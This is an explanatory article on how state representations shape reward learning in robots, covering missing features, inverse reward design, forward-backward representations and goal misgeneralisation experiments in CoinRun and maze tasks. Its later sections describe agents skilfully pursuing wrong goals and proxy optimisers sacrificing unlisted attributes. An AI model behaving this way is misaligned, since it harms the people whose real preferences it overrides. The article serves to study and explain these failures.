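# How the representation of states shapes what a learned objective generalises to and whether plans made with it work

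## What does it mean to learn an objective over a representation of states?

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. The owner wants the arm to keep the mug away from the laptop, but no one has programmed this preference into the robot, so it has to infer it from her behaviour. She may guide the arm through the task by hand, push it aside when it passes over the keyboard, or pick the better of two paths on a screen. Researchers call inference from such demonstrations, corrections or comparisons *reward learning*, and several robotics groups study it using versions of this task.

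The robot makes every inference in terms of some description of the world. A camera image of the desk contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, while the owner considers a few things, such as whether the mug tilts and how close it is to the laptop. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that many failures of robot learning come from *representation misalignment*, a mismatch between the quantities a machine uses and those people use to judge the same task. They also propose a formal measure of this mismatch. Researchers in automated planning have a related concern, because the description of a problem also affects whether a computer can find a plan at all.

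### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the angle of every joint in the arm, the positions of the mug, the laptop and the owner, and how full the mug is. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, add the usual assumption that a state holds enough information to predict what comes next without knowledge of the past. Real robots rarely have the full state, so they work from observations such as camera images and joint readings.

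An *action* is something the robot does to change the state, such as a small arm movement. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one complete path of the mug across the desk. A *plan* is a sequence of actions the robot chooses in advance, whereas a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for whatever the robot observes. To plan, the robot must predict the effects of its actions, and a predictor learned from data is called a *world model*. Many planners also estimate the *cost-to-go*, which is the number of steps or the total cost remaining to reach the goal. A planning problem is *tractable* if a planner can solve it with a realistic amount of computation.

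An *objective* is what a system is trying to achieve. A *reward function* formalises it by giving each state a score, and the reward of a trajectory is usually the sum of the scores along it. Whether such a sum can express an objective depends on what the state records. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that must not let mail sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. If the state records only whether mail is waiting, no way of scoring individual states can express this requirement. Adding the waiting time to the state solves the problem but creates many more states.

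### The representation φ

The *representation*, written φ, is the function that turns a state or an observation into the quantities a learner works with. In much of robotics, an engineer chooses these quantities by hand, and each one is called a *feature*. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four relevant features for its version of the coffee task: the gripper's horizontal distance to the laptop, its height above the table, its horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup is. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and the robot has to work out that they are irrelevant to the task.

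Logic-based planning describes the world with *fluents*, named properties that can change over time. "The gripper holds the mug" is a fluent that is either true or false, while a cloth's width is a fluent with a numerical value, such as 30 cm. The office robot example from Boutilier and colleagues has six fluents. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab take five values each, and the other four are true or false, so there are 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 possible states. An engineer doesn't need to list them all, because each action can be described by only the few fluents it changes.

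A neural network can also produce the representation. It maps an image to an *embedding*, or latent vector, which is a list of numbers whose individual coordinates have no assigned meaning. Embeddings lie in a *latent space*, and a system can use the distance between two of them to measure how similar two situations are. Alternatively, φ can pass the raw observation through unchanged. In theory this loses nothing, but Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that learning a robust reward from raw observations takes a massive amount of diverse data, which has to come from people.

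The simplest reward over a representation is a weighted sum:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each weight sets how much a feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and this assumption is still standard. Replacing the sum with a neural network f, so that r(s) = f(φ(s)), lets the reward combine features in nonlinear ways. But φ(s) is still the network's only input, so two states with the same representation get the same reward, however large the network is. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) also observe in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features restricts the rewards a robot can learn, whether the reward function is linear or neural. An objective is *realisable*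 if the chosen representation can express it exactly.

### Learning the weights from choices

To get from the owner's behaviour to the weights, the robot needs an assumption about how her behaviour depends on what she wants. If she always chose the best available path, one choice would rule out every set of weights that ranked another path higher. People make mistakes, so most work uses the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For a path τ with total reward R(τ),

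P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′))

where the sum runs over all the paths τ′ she could have chosen (with continuous paths it becomes an integral). The number β stands for how reliably she chooses. At zero her choices are random, and as β goes to infinity she always picks the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. When there are only two options the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, the usual one for comparisons, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

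Take two features, closeness to the laptop and distance travelled, each added up along the path. Suppose the owner's weights are −2 for closeness and −1 for distance. A direct path over the corner of the laptop has closeness 2 and distance 1, so its reward is −4 − 1 = −5. A detour has closeness 0.5 and distance 2, for a reward of −1 − 2 = −3. With β = 1, the probability that she picks the detour is

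e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0067) ≈ 0.88

The robot can run the calculation in reverse, inferring what she cares about from the path she picks. The one rival hypothesis is that she cares only about short paths, so the closeness weight is 0. The rewards would then be −1 for the direct path and −2 for the detour, and she would pick the detour with probability 0.27. If the robot starts with even odds between the two hypotheses and she picks the detour, its belief that she minds about the laptop rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. Three such choices bring it to about 97%.

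With many features, the robot cannot list hypotheses like this, so it adjusts the weights step by step. To learn from demonstrations, it compares the feature totals of her paths with those of the paths its current weights would produce, and shifts the weights to reduce the difference. It learns similarly from a push on the arm. If she pushes it from the direct path to the detour, closeness falls by 1.5 and distance rises by 1, so the simplest update makes the robot avoid the laptop more strongly but also tolerate longer routes, which she never asked for. In their 2022 experiments, Bobu and colleagues changed only the weight of the feature that moved the most, because earlier work had found that people find it easier to correct one thing at a time.

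*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the use of exponentials. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. The Boltzmann model is then the distribution that assumes the least beyond this (the one with maximum entropy), and β rises as the shortfall shrinks. The model still treats errors as noise, though real errors can be systematic. A wrong β also does damage, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that assuming people to be more reliable than they are is particularly harmful. In the mug example, suppose the owner clicks on the direct path by accident. At β = 1, this click favours the hypothesis that she does not mind about the laptop by about six to one. At β = 5, it favours that hypothesis by more than 20,000 to one, so a robot that began with even odds would be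 almost certain, after one slip, that she does not mind.

### Copying actions and learning a reward

*Imitation learning* uses demonstrations more directly, by fitting a policy to the owner's actions without inferring their purpose. This needs no model of how people choose, but it copies her mistakes and ties the policy to the circumstances of the demonstrations. If the laptop was always on the left while she was teaching, the robot may learn to swing right. If the laptop is then moved to the right, the copied movement carries the coffee over it. A robot that has learned a penalty for closeness to the laptop can plan a new path. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

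*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares the two approaches in a small example. The copied policy repeats the expert's action wherever the expert has been and acts at random everywhere else. In a changed environment, its behaviour can be meaningless and may violate constraints that the old environment did not have. This is a crude form of imitation, though. A neural policy interpolates between the situations in its training data, and might well learn to steer around the laptop if the laptop's position varied enough in that data.

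A learned reward also may not transfer to a new setting. Many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inferring a reward from behaviour as an ill-posed problem. Abbeel and Ng's method could closely match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward, but that is enough only while the setting stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes how demonstrations in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For instance, they carry no information about states the expert could not reach. If the arm could never get to the far end of the desk, its owner's paths cannot show whether she minds coffee there. Earlier theory showed that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics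 (ways in which the world responds to actions) can remove the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against.

Their guarantees, however, assume that the true reward is linear in features the learner already has. The case for learning rewards rather than copying actions therefore depends on someone first getting the representation right. Imitation also depends on the representation, because a policy that takes φ as its input cannot react to anything φ leaves out.

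### Three claims about the representation

The idea that the representation shapes a robot's learning and behavior contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**The representation limits which objectives a robot can learn.** If φ is fixed, states with the same representation must get the same score. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives an example in which a robot should avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. A model whose input did not include whether the cup was open learned the same thing for both. Researchers still disagree about how often a missing feature is the actual problem outside such constructed cases, and whether a robot can notice that a feature is missing and get someone to supply it.

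**The representation also affects which objective the robot learns, out of all those that fit the data.** One demonstration of a careful path past the laptop could also come from an owner who likes curved paths, or who only wants the cup upright. The robot may learn from a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the desired outcome that holds in the training data but not in general. This does no harm until there is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The robot may then pursue the wrong objective as skilfully as before, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

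This claim is harder to test because better data can remove the same ambiguity. Ngui and colleagues placed an irrelevant cup beside the laptop and taught several models by moving the arm away. Every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. With this data, a model that described each object by its type and its position relative to the gripper learned something close to the intended feature. An older model, which received only the robot's state and the objects' coordinates, still failed. Neither the new data nor the richer description was enough alone in this small test, which used teaching data the researchers produced themselves.

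**Even when the objective is correct, the representation affects whether a robot can find a plan and whether people can read it.** The number of states grows exponentially with the number of fluents, so adding ten true-or-false fluents multiplies it by 1,024. A good set of fluents also gives the planner structure to exploit. For the office robot, a full table of what happens when it moves one step counterclockwise has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same action with 66 numbers, because each fluent's next value depends on very little else. A person can also check a plan that passes through "the gripper holds the mug" and "the mug is on the coaster" more easily than the same plan written as a series of points in a latent space. If a robot never gets the mug to the coaster, the cause may be a bad choice of φ, a weak search method or an inaccurate world model,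 and these are hard to tell apart from the outside.

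## What goes wrong when the features leave out something people care about?

Two states with the same representation always get the same reward, because any reward built on φ has the form r(s) = f(φ(s)). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then

r(s₁) = f(φ(s₁)) = f(φ(s₂)) = r(s₂)

More data cannot fix this, because data only changes f. Under the Boltzmann model, the robot will still predict that the owner has exactly a one-half chance of picking s₁ over s₂, even after watching her pick s₁ a thousand times. It also cannot learn which of two paths she prefers if their states match in φ at every step. If f is a weighted sum of the features, the paths only need to have the same feature totals for this to happen. Symbolic planners have a similar problem, since a goal written in fluents cannot distinguish two situations in which every fluent has the same value.

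The robot still has to account for the owner's choices using whatever features it has, so a missing feature causes more than indifference, which would be a fairly mild problem on its own.

### How a missing feature spoils the others

Suppose path A takes the mug across the laptop and has length 1.0, while path B goes round and has length 1.3. The owner prefers B. The robot's only feature is length, and its reward is r = −w × length, so a positive w means that shorter paths are better. With β = 1, the probability that she picks B is

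P(B) = e^(−1.3w) / (e^(−1.0w) + e^(−1.3w)) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.3w))

At w = 1 this gives P(B) = 0.43. The probability rises as w falls, reaches one half at w = 0, and keeps rising below zero, so no finite w fits her choice best. If the designer keeps w between −1 and 1, the fit gives w = −1 and P(B) = 0.57. The robot's estimate of its owner's preferences then favours long paths. With no laptop on the desk, it will rank the path of length 1.3 above the path of length 1.0, and a path of length 3 above both.

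Watching her for longer does not fix this. Suppose she always goes round a laptop when there is one and otherwise takes the short path. If a laptop was on the desk for half of her choices, the best fit is w = 0. Without the cap, the best fit is about −3.7 if it was there three quarters of the time and about +3.7 if it was there a quarter of the time. The weight that should describe her feelings about long paths depends entirely on how often a laptop was on the desk. Now suppose the robot has a second feature, which is 1 if a path crosses a laptop and 0 otherwise, with a penalty weight also capped at 1. In the half-and-half case, both weights come out at 1, and the robot goes round laptops and otherwise takes the short path.

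The same thing happens with physical corrections. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm to keep it away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but her push also changes its height above the table, so it learns to move closer to the table. To see how common this is, the researchers had 12 people correct an arm carrying a cup. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, they still changed the values of the features it did have by a non-negligible amount, so a standard learner would have changed its weights.

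### Matching the expert's features

Perhaps the robot could avoid the trouble by not relying on the weights. The method of Abbeel and Ng can do without the expert's true reward because it matches her average feature values instead. Let γ be a number just below 1, by which each step counts for less than the step before. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are its average discounted feature totals:

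μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If the true reward is w*·φ(s), the weights are the same at every step and come out of the sum, so the policy's expected total reward is w*·μ(π). Suppose the robot finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, μ(π_E). Then

|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second uses Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the length of w* is at most 1. To find π̃, their algorithm picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is below ε.

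*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that many policies can share the same feature expectations. This is harmless if the reward is linear in the features φ, because all of those policies earn the same reward, but it becomes a problem when φ omits something people care about. For example, if length is the only feature, a winding path of length 1.3 over the keyboard matches the owner's detour exactly.

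Abbeel and Ng consider the case where the true reward is w*·φ(s) plus a leftover term e(s). They show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest size of e, and call this a "graceful degradation". But over a whole run, e can make the learned policy's return differ from the expert's by as much as (max e − min e)/(1 − γ), the full spread of e at every step. This is reassuring when e is a small modelling error, but when e is the penalty for holding coffee over a laptop, a robot could hold coffee over the laptop the whole time and still satisfy the bound.

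Even a complete list of features is not enough if the reward combines them nonlinearly. Suppose half of the cups the owner carries are open, and she minds only about open cups near the laptop. She carries closed cups over the laptop and open ones around it, so the features "open" and "near the laptop" each average 0.5. A robot that carries open cups over the laptop and closed ones around it has the same averages, but does what she objects to in half of its deliveries. φ gives all four combinations of the features different values, so a neural reward could express her objective. A weighted sum could too if someone added the product of the two features as a third feature.

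The units of the features also matter. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the guarantee holds only when the features have the same scaling as in the true reward. The derivation shows that a mismatch of ε can lower the total reward by 100ε if the features are in units that make the length of w* equal to 100.

### When an incomplete objective does unlimited harm

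The length-only robot went wrong because it learned a bad weight, but leaving out a feature can do harm even when the weights on the others are sensible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which a person wants more of. Possible states must satisfy a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C increases with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a *proxy utility*, an increasing function of only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps raising it towards the highest value it can reach.

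If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

That isn't necessarily bad for the person, and a small example shows what it depends on. Suppose she cares about the speed of delivery, x, and the safety of the laptop, y, with the constraint x + y ≤ 0 (zero is a reference point). Let her utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that each attribute matters more the less she has of it. The robot's proxy is x alone.

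| Speed x | Safety y | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The robot starts on the first row and initially raises her utility. By the third row it has undone that gain, and her utility then falls without limit unless y reaches a lower bound.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under two conditions. First, for every level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u must form a compact set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach something impossible or something worse than u. Second, the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. If both hold, optimising any increasing proxy that leaves out the attribute eventually drives utility below u, whichever optimisation method the robot uses. They also prove a converse,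 that if the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or above. Diminishing returns like those in the table are one way to satisfy the compactness condition.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system optimises only the first two, which are easier to measure. Utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair. If no attribute could fall below zero, the damage would be modest. The system would finish with two attributes at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, while the best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5.

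The conclusion doesn't follow if the person will trade the attributes at a constant rate. If her utility in the table were x + y, it would stay at zero however far the robot went. The conclusion also doesn't follow if the floors are high. For a mug robot, the floor is a ruined laptop, which is bad but limited. Nor does it follow if the robot stops early, or if the omitted attributes don't compete with the ones it is optimising. The theorem is best read as a warning about powerful optimisers in worlds with many trade-offs. Economists have studied a similar problem in incentive schemes, where people paid for what an employer can measure pursue that at the expense of what the employer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates that literature to reward design.

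Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy would then be a gain in utility, but it is hard to see how to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot can destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, so her safest move is to switch it off at once. But if the robot sacrifices no more of any attribute than it has to, she can improve her situation by having it work on the attributes she currently cares about most and changing the list as her priorities shift. This requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and she can only list attributes she has thought of.

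### Staying uncertain about what training never showed

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target. She expects the terrain to be dirt and grass, prefers the robot to drive on dirt, and doesn't think about lava. When the robot encounters lava, it will drive straight through if it takes her reward literally.

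Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that her reward produces in that environment. The probability that her true weights are w is then

P(w | her reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, and β stands for how good she is at designing rewards. The training environment had no lava, so the lava feature is zero on every path through it. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero in both the numerator and Z(w), and Alice's reward provides no evidence about it. If the robot had no idea about lava beforehand, it still has none, while its beliefs about dirt and grass become much sharper.

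This uncertainty affects the robot's choice of route only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose each step scores −1, the route through one lava cell takes 5 steps, and the detour takes 8. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. A robot that maximises its expected reward drives through the lava, because that route scores −5 on average and the detour scores −8. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the lava route could score −15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning.

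The experiments used grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava made up 5% of the test maps. When each kind of terrain, including lava, had its own feature, the cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than the literal one. A harder test had no lava feature. Each cell instead produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because lava produced unfamiliar combinations of numbers, and many rewards that fitted the training data equally well assigned different values to those combinations.

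The result was noticeably worse in a third version, where a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Lava had to get one of those labels, and there was a fair chance that at least one lava cell would be labelled as target. The method is therefore still limited when φ cannot tell states apart. It helps when φ distinguishes a new kind of state whose reward nobody has specified. If φ has the same value for lava as for the target, the robot has no reason to be uncertain about the lava.

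The method has other limitations. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions. Their experiments used linear rewards and simulated designers. A later paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), notes that the set of rewards the robot considers possible can differ from the set the designer can write down. A robot could therefore consider features that its designer left out of the reward, as long as the robot's representation contains them.

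### Noticing that no feature explains a correction

A person who pushes the robot gives it information that Alice's robot never had, because the push may make no sense in terms of the features the robot has. Bobu and colleagues turned this idea into a test in their 2018 paper. They treat β, the reliability of the person's choices, as something to estimate from each push. If she wants the mug lower, she'll push down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the mug happens to drop a little, then height probably wasn't what she had in mind. For each push u, the robot calculates the gentlest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount, and estimates

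β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. With k = 7 and ‖u‖² = 4, a push that was nearly as gentle as possible (‖u*‖² = 3.5) gives β̂ = 7, while a very roundabout one (‖u*‖² = 0.5) gives β̂ = 1. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it has, and scales its update by that probability. If the probability is near zero, its weights stay as they were.

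The researchers set the conversion using the recorded pushes from their first 12 volunteers, where β̂ was significantly higher for corrections to a feature the robot had. Then 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or gripped it at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired feature values than the standard update did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They did not rate it higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted, as one would expect, since ignoring a correction doesn't satisfy it. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers told participants what to correct and 10 of the 12 had technical backgrounds.

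*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot assigned a probability to each combination of β and weights on three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table, it put most of the probability on the correct weights and a high β. After one that kept the cup away from a person's body, for which it had no feature, it spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The robot can then stop and ask for help, and a person might teach it the missing feature.

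Whether the test works depends on what else the person could have done. It fails completely in the example with paths A and B, because someone who loved long paths would pick B every time, so the robot can explain the owner's choice perfectly with a negative w and a high β. If there were also a path C of length 2.0 that avoided the laptop, someone who loved long paths would pick C, and someone who loved short ones would still pick A. No combination of w and β would then make B more than 35% likely, compared with 33% for picking at random, and this poor fit is a clear sign that something other than length is involved.

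A robot with a more flexible reward is less likely to leave out something people care about, but when it does, the omission is harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that with a more expressive set of hypotheses, the robot will more often find an explanation that fits a given input reasonably well and treat the remaining mismatch as ordinary noise. It would then need many more demonstrations before no single explanation fit them all.

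### Could one representation serve every reward?

A more ambitious answer is to build a representation that leaves nothing out, before anyone has said what they want. *Forward-backward* (FB) representation learning is a prominent attempt. The robot first uses experience without any reward to train two networks, F and B. Their product F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) estimates how likely the robot is to reach state s′ and take action a′ later, if it takes action a in state s and then follows a policy labelled z. The estimate is relative to how common s′ and a′ are in the data. When a reward arrives, the robot averages the outputs of B, weighted by the reward, to get z, a list of d numbers that is all the information it keeps about the reward. It then follows the policy with that label, without further training.

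Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, this works exactly only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. The likelihoods for one policy form a square table with a row and a column for each pair. This table is always invertible, so its rank equals the number of pairs, while the product of F and B has rank at most d. An office robot with 400 states and, say, five actions would therefore need at least 2,000 dimensions. If the states are continuous, like the position of a mug, no finite d is enough.

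If d is too small, there is some nonzero reward for which z is zero. The robot then predicts that every action has zero value, although the true values cannot all be zero. Scaling up that reward makes the error arbitrarily large. Adding it to any other reward leaves z unchanged, so the robot behaves identically for two people whose objectives differ by that reward. The limit on indistinguishable states therefore applies to whole objectives too.

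Multiplying a reward by 1,000 multiplies all its values by 1,000 without changing the best policy, so "arbitrarily large errors" are less serious than they sound. The proof also does not show which rewards the representation loses. They could be strange patterns that nobody would ask for, or include a preference about laptops.

The paper's experiments mostly concern a different weakness, that F and the policies depend on each other. In a toy world with three states and three actions, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues' simpler version, *one-step FB*, learns only the future behaviour of the policy that collected the data and then improves on that policy once. Its errors fell to one ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps, though it had an easier target. Across ten sets of simulated robot tasks, one-step FB beat FB on eight and was best or close to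 best among seven methods on five. It scored 645 on four-legged locomotion, compared with 246 for FB, but it scored 3 on moving a single cube, where the best method scored 30.

One-step FB also compresses the world into a limited number of dimensions, so it cannot represent every reward. Its scores suggest that a compact representation can still handle a useful range of tasks, but those tasks were things like walking, running and getting through mazes. None tested whether the representation had kept the kind of detail that a particular owner might care about.

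## Why do irrelevant features make a learned objective fail in new situations?

To avoid leaving out a feature the owner cares about, a designer might give the robot every joint angle, every object on the desk and every pixel. But the extra features also give the robot many more ways to explain her choices. If every laptop she has owned was silver, "keep coffee away from laptops" and "keep coffee away from silver things" fit her behaviour equally well, so which objective the robot learns depends on the learning algorithm and the representation. If it learns the second, it won't keep coffee away from a black laptop she buys later.

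### The same data, two goals

Suppose an agent explores mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, which in training is always a red cross. One feature is 1 for red things and 0 for everything else, and another does the same for crosses. If the agent scores objects by a weighted sum, the training data require only that

w_red + w_cross = 1

The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all satisfy this. A million more red crosses would not rule out any of them. Statisticians call such weights *non-identifiable*.

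The learning algorithm still has to return one solution, and many algorithms tend to return one with small weights. This happens either because the designer penalises large weights or because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, starts from zero and stops at the nearest solution. Here the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is (0.5, 0.5). A blue cross and a red ring then both score 0.5, so the agent has no reason to favour either.

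If the encoding counts a cross as 2 instead of 1, the requirement becomes w_red + 2w_cross = 1, and the smallest solution is w_red = 0.2 and w_cross = 0.4. In a red cross, colour then contributes 0.2 to the score and shape contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The agent therefore prefers a blue cross (0.8) to a red ring (0.2), although it has seen the same objects and earned the same rewards as before. Doubling a feature's value makes its contribution four times the other's, because its weight grows twice as fast and is then multiplied by 2.

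A neural network that learns from images responds more strongly to some properties of an image than to others, even though nobody writes feature sizes into it. The more salient properties get more of the credit.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game with randomly generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

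Goal misgeneralisation is the skilful pursuit of the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues define it formally by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. In the first, the agent maximises a reward, and the path's probability is averaged over many possible rewards. In the second, the agent follows a fixed policy without a goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if the path is more probable under the first explanation and the true reward is still low.

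The reward in CoinRun was correct. Going right and reaching the coin earned the same amount in training, and going right appears to be easier to learn. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the two goals match only imperfectly in training. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but each chest needed a key and keys were scarce in training. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

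Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found a more specific explanation than the obvious one, that colour is easier to see than shape.

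Their agents received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid can hardly see a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem. One that relies on the green grid can see both objects, and may choose the green line because its shape is familiar. When the researchers retrained 100 agents, changing only the random seed (which sets the initial weights and the training levels), some preferred the green line and others the gem. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. The choice of grid is only part of the explanation, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red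 line. But the apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from the way the input encoded colour, and the random seed determined which part of the encoding an agent used.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts these preferences. Their agents navigated mazes of 8 × 8 cells, which they saw as colour images. Each agent trained for 3 million steps to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then trained for another 3 million on a second object. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298.

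The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. The set included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

Agents mostly behaved consistently in such mazes, even though training didn't require it, having only ever rewarded each agent for reaching one object. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the scores into choice probabilities. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it would choose more often in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy, excluding near-ties.

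Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. The two experiments used different networks, objects and image sizes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that in Langosco and colleagues' maze, shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, which would make shape a poor guide. In Brown and Young's mazes, the cross was the most salient feature and black, the colour of the walls, was the least.

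Agents also kept pursuing early goals after training on new ones. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross.

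To explain these results, Brown and Young model an agent of 4.8 million parameters with just ten numbers, which they call latent variables, w. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ·Sw

where S is a table of *saliencies* that is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A term with strength τ discourages complete certainty, so the simulation settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. In training without distractors, w only ever moves in the direction Sᵀφ_goal. Another object φ′ therefore gains value in proportion to φ′·SSᵀφ_goal, which acts as a measure of its similarity to the goal. With saliencies of 1 for red and 2 for cross, 1/τ = 1 and w starting at zero,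 this gives the same 0.2 and 0.8 as before.

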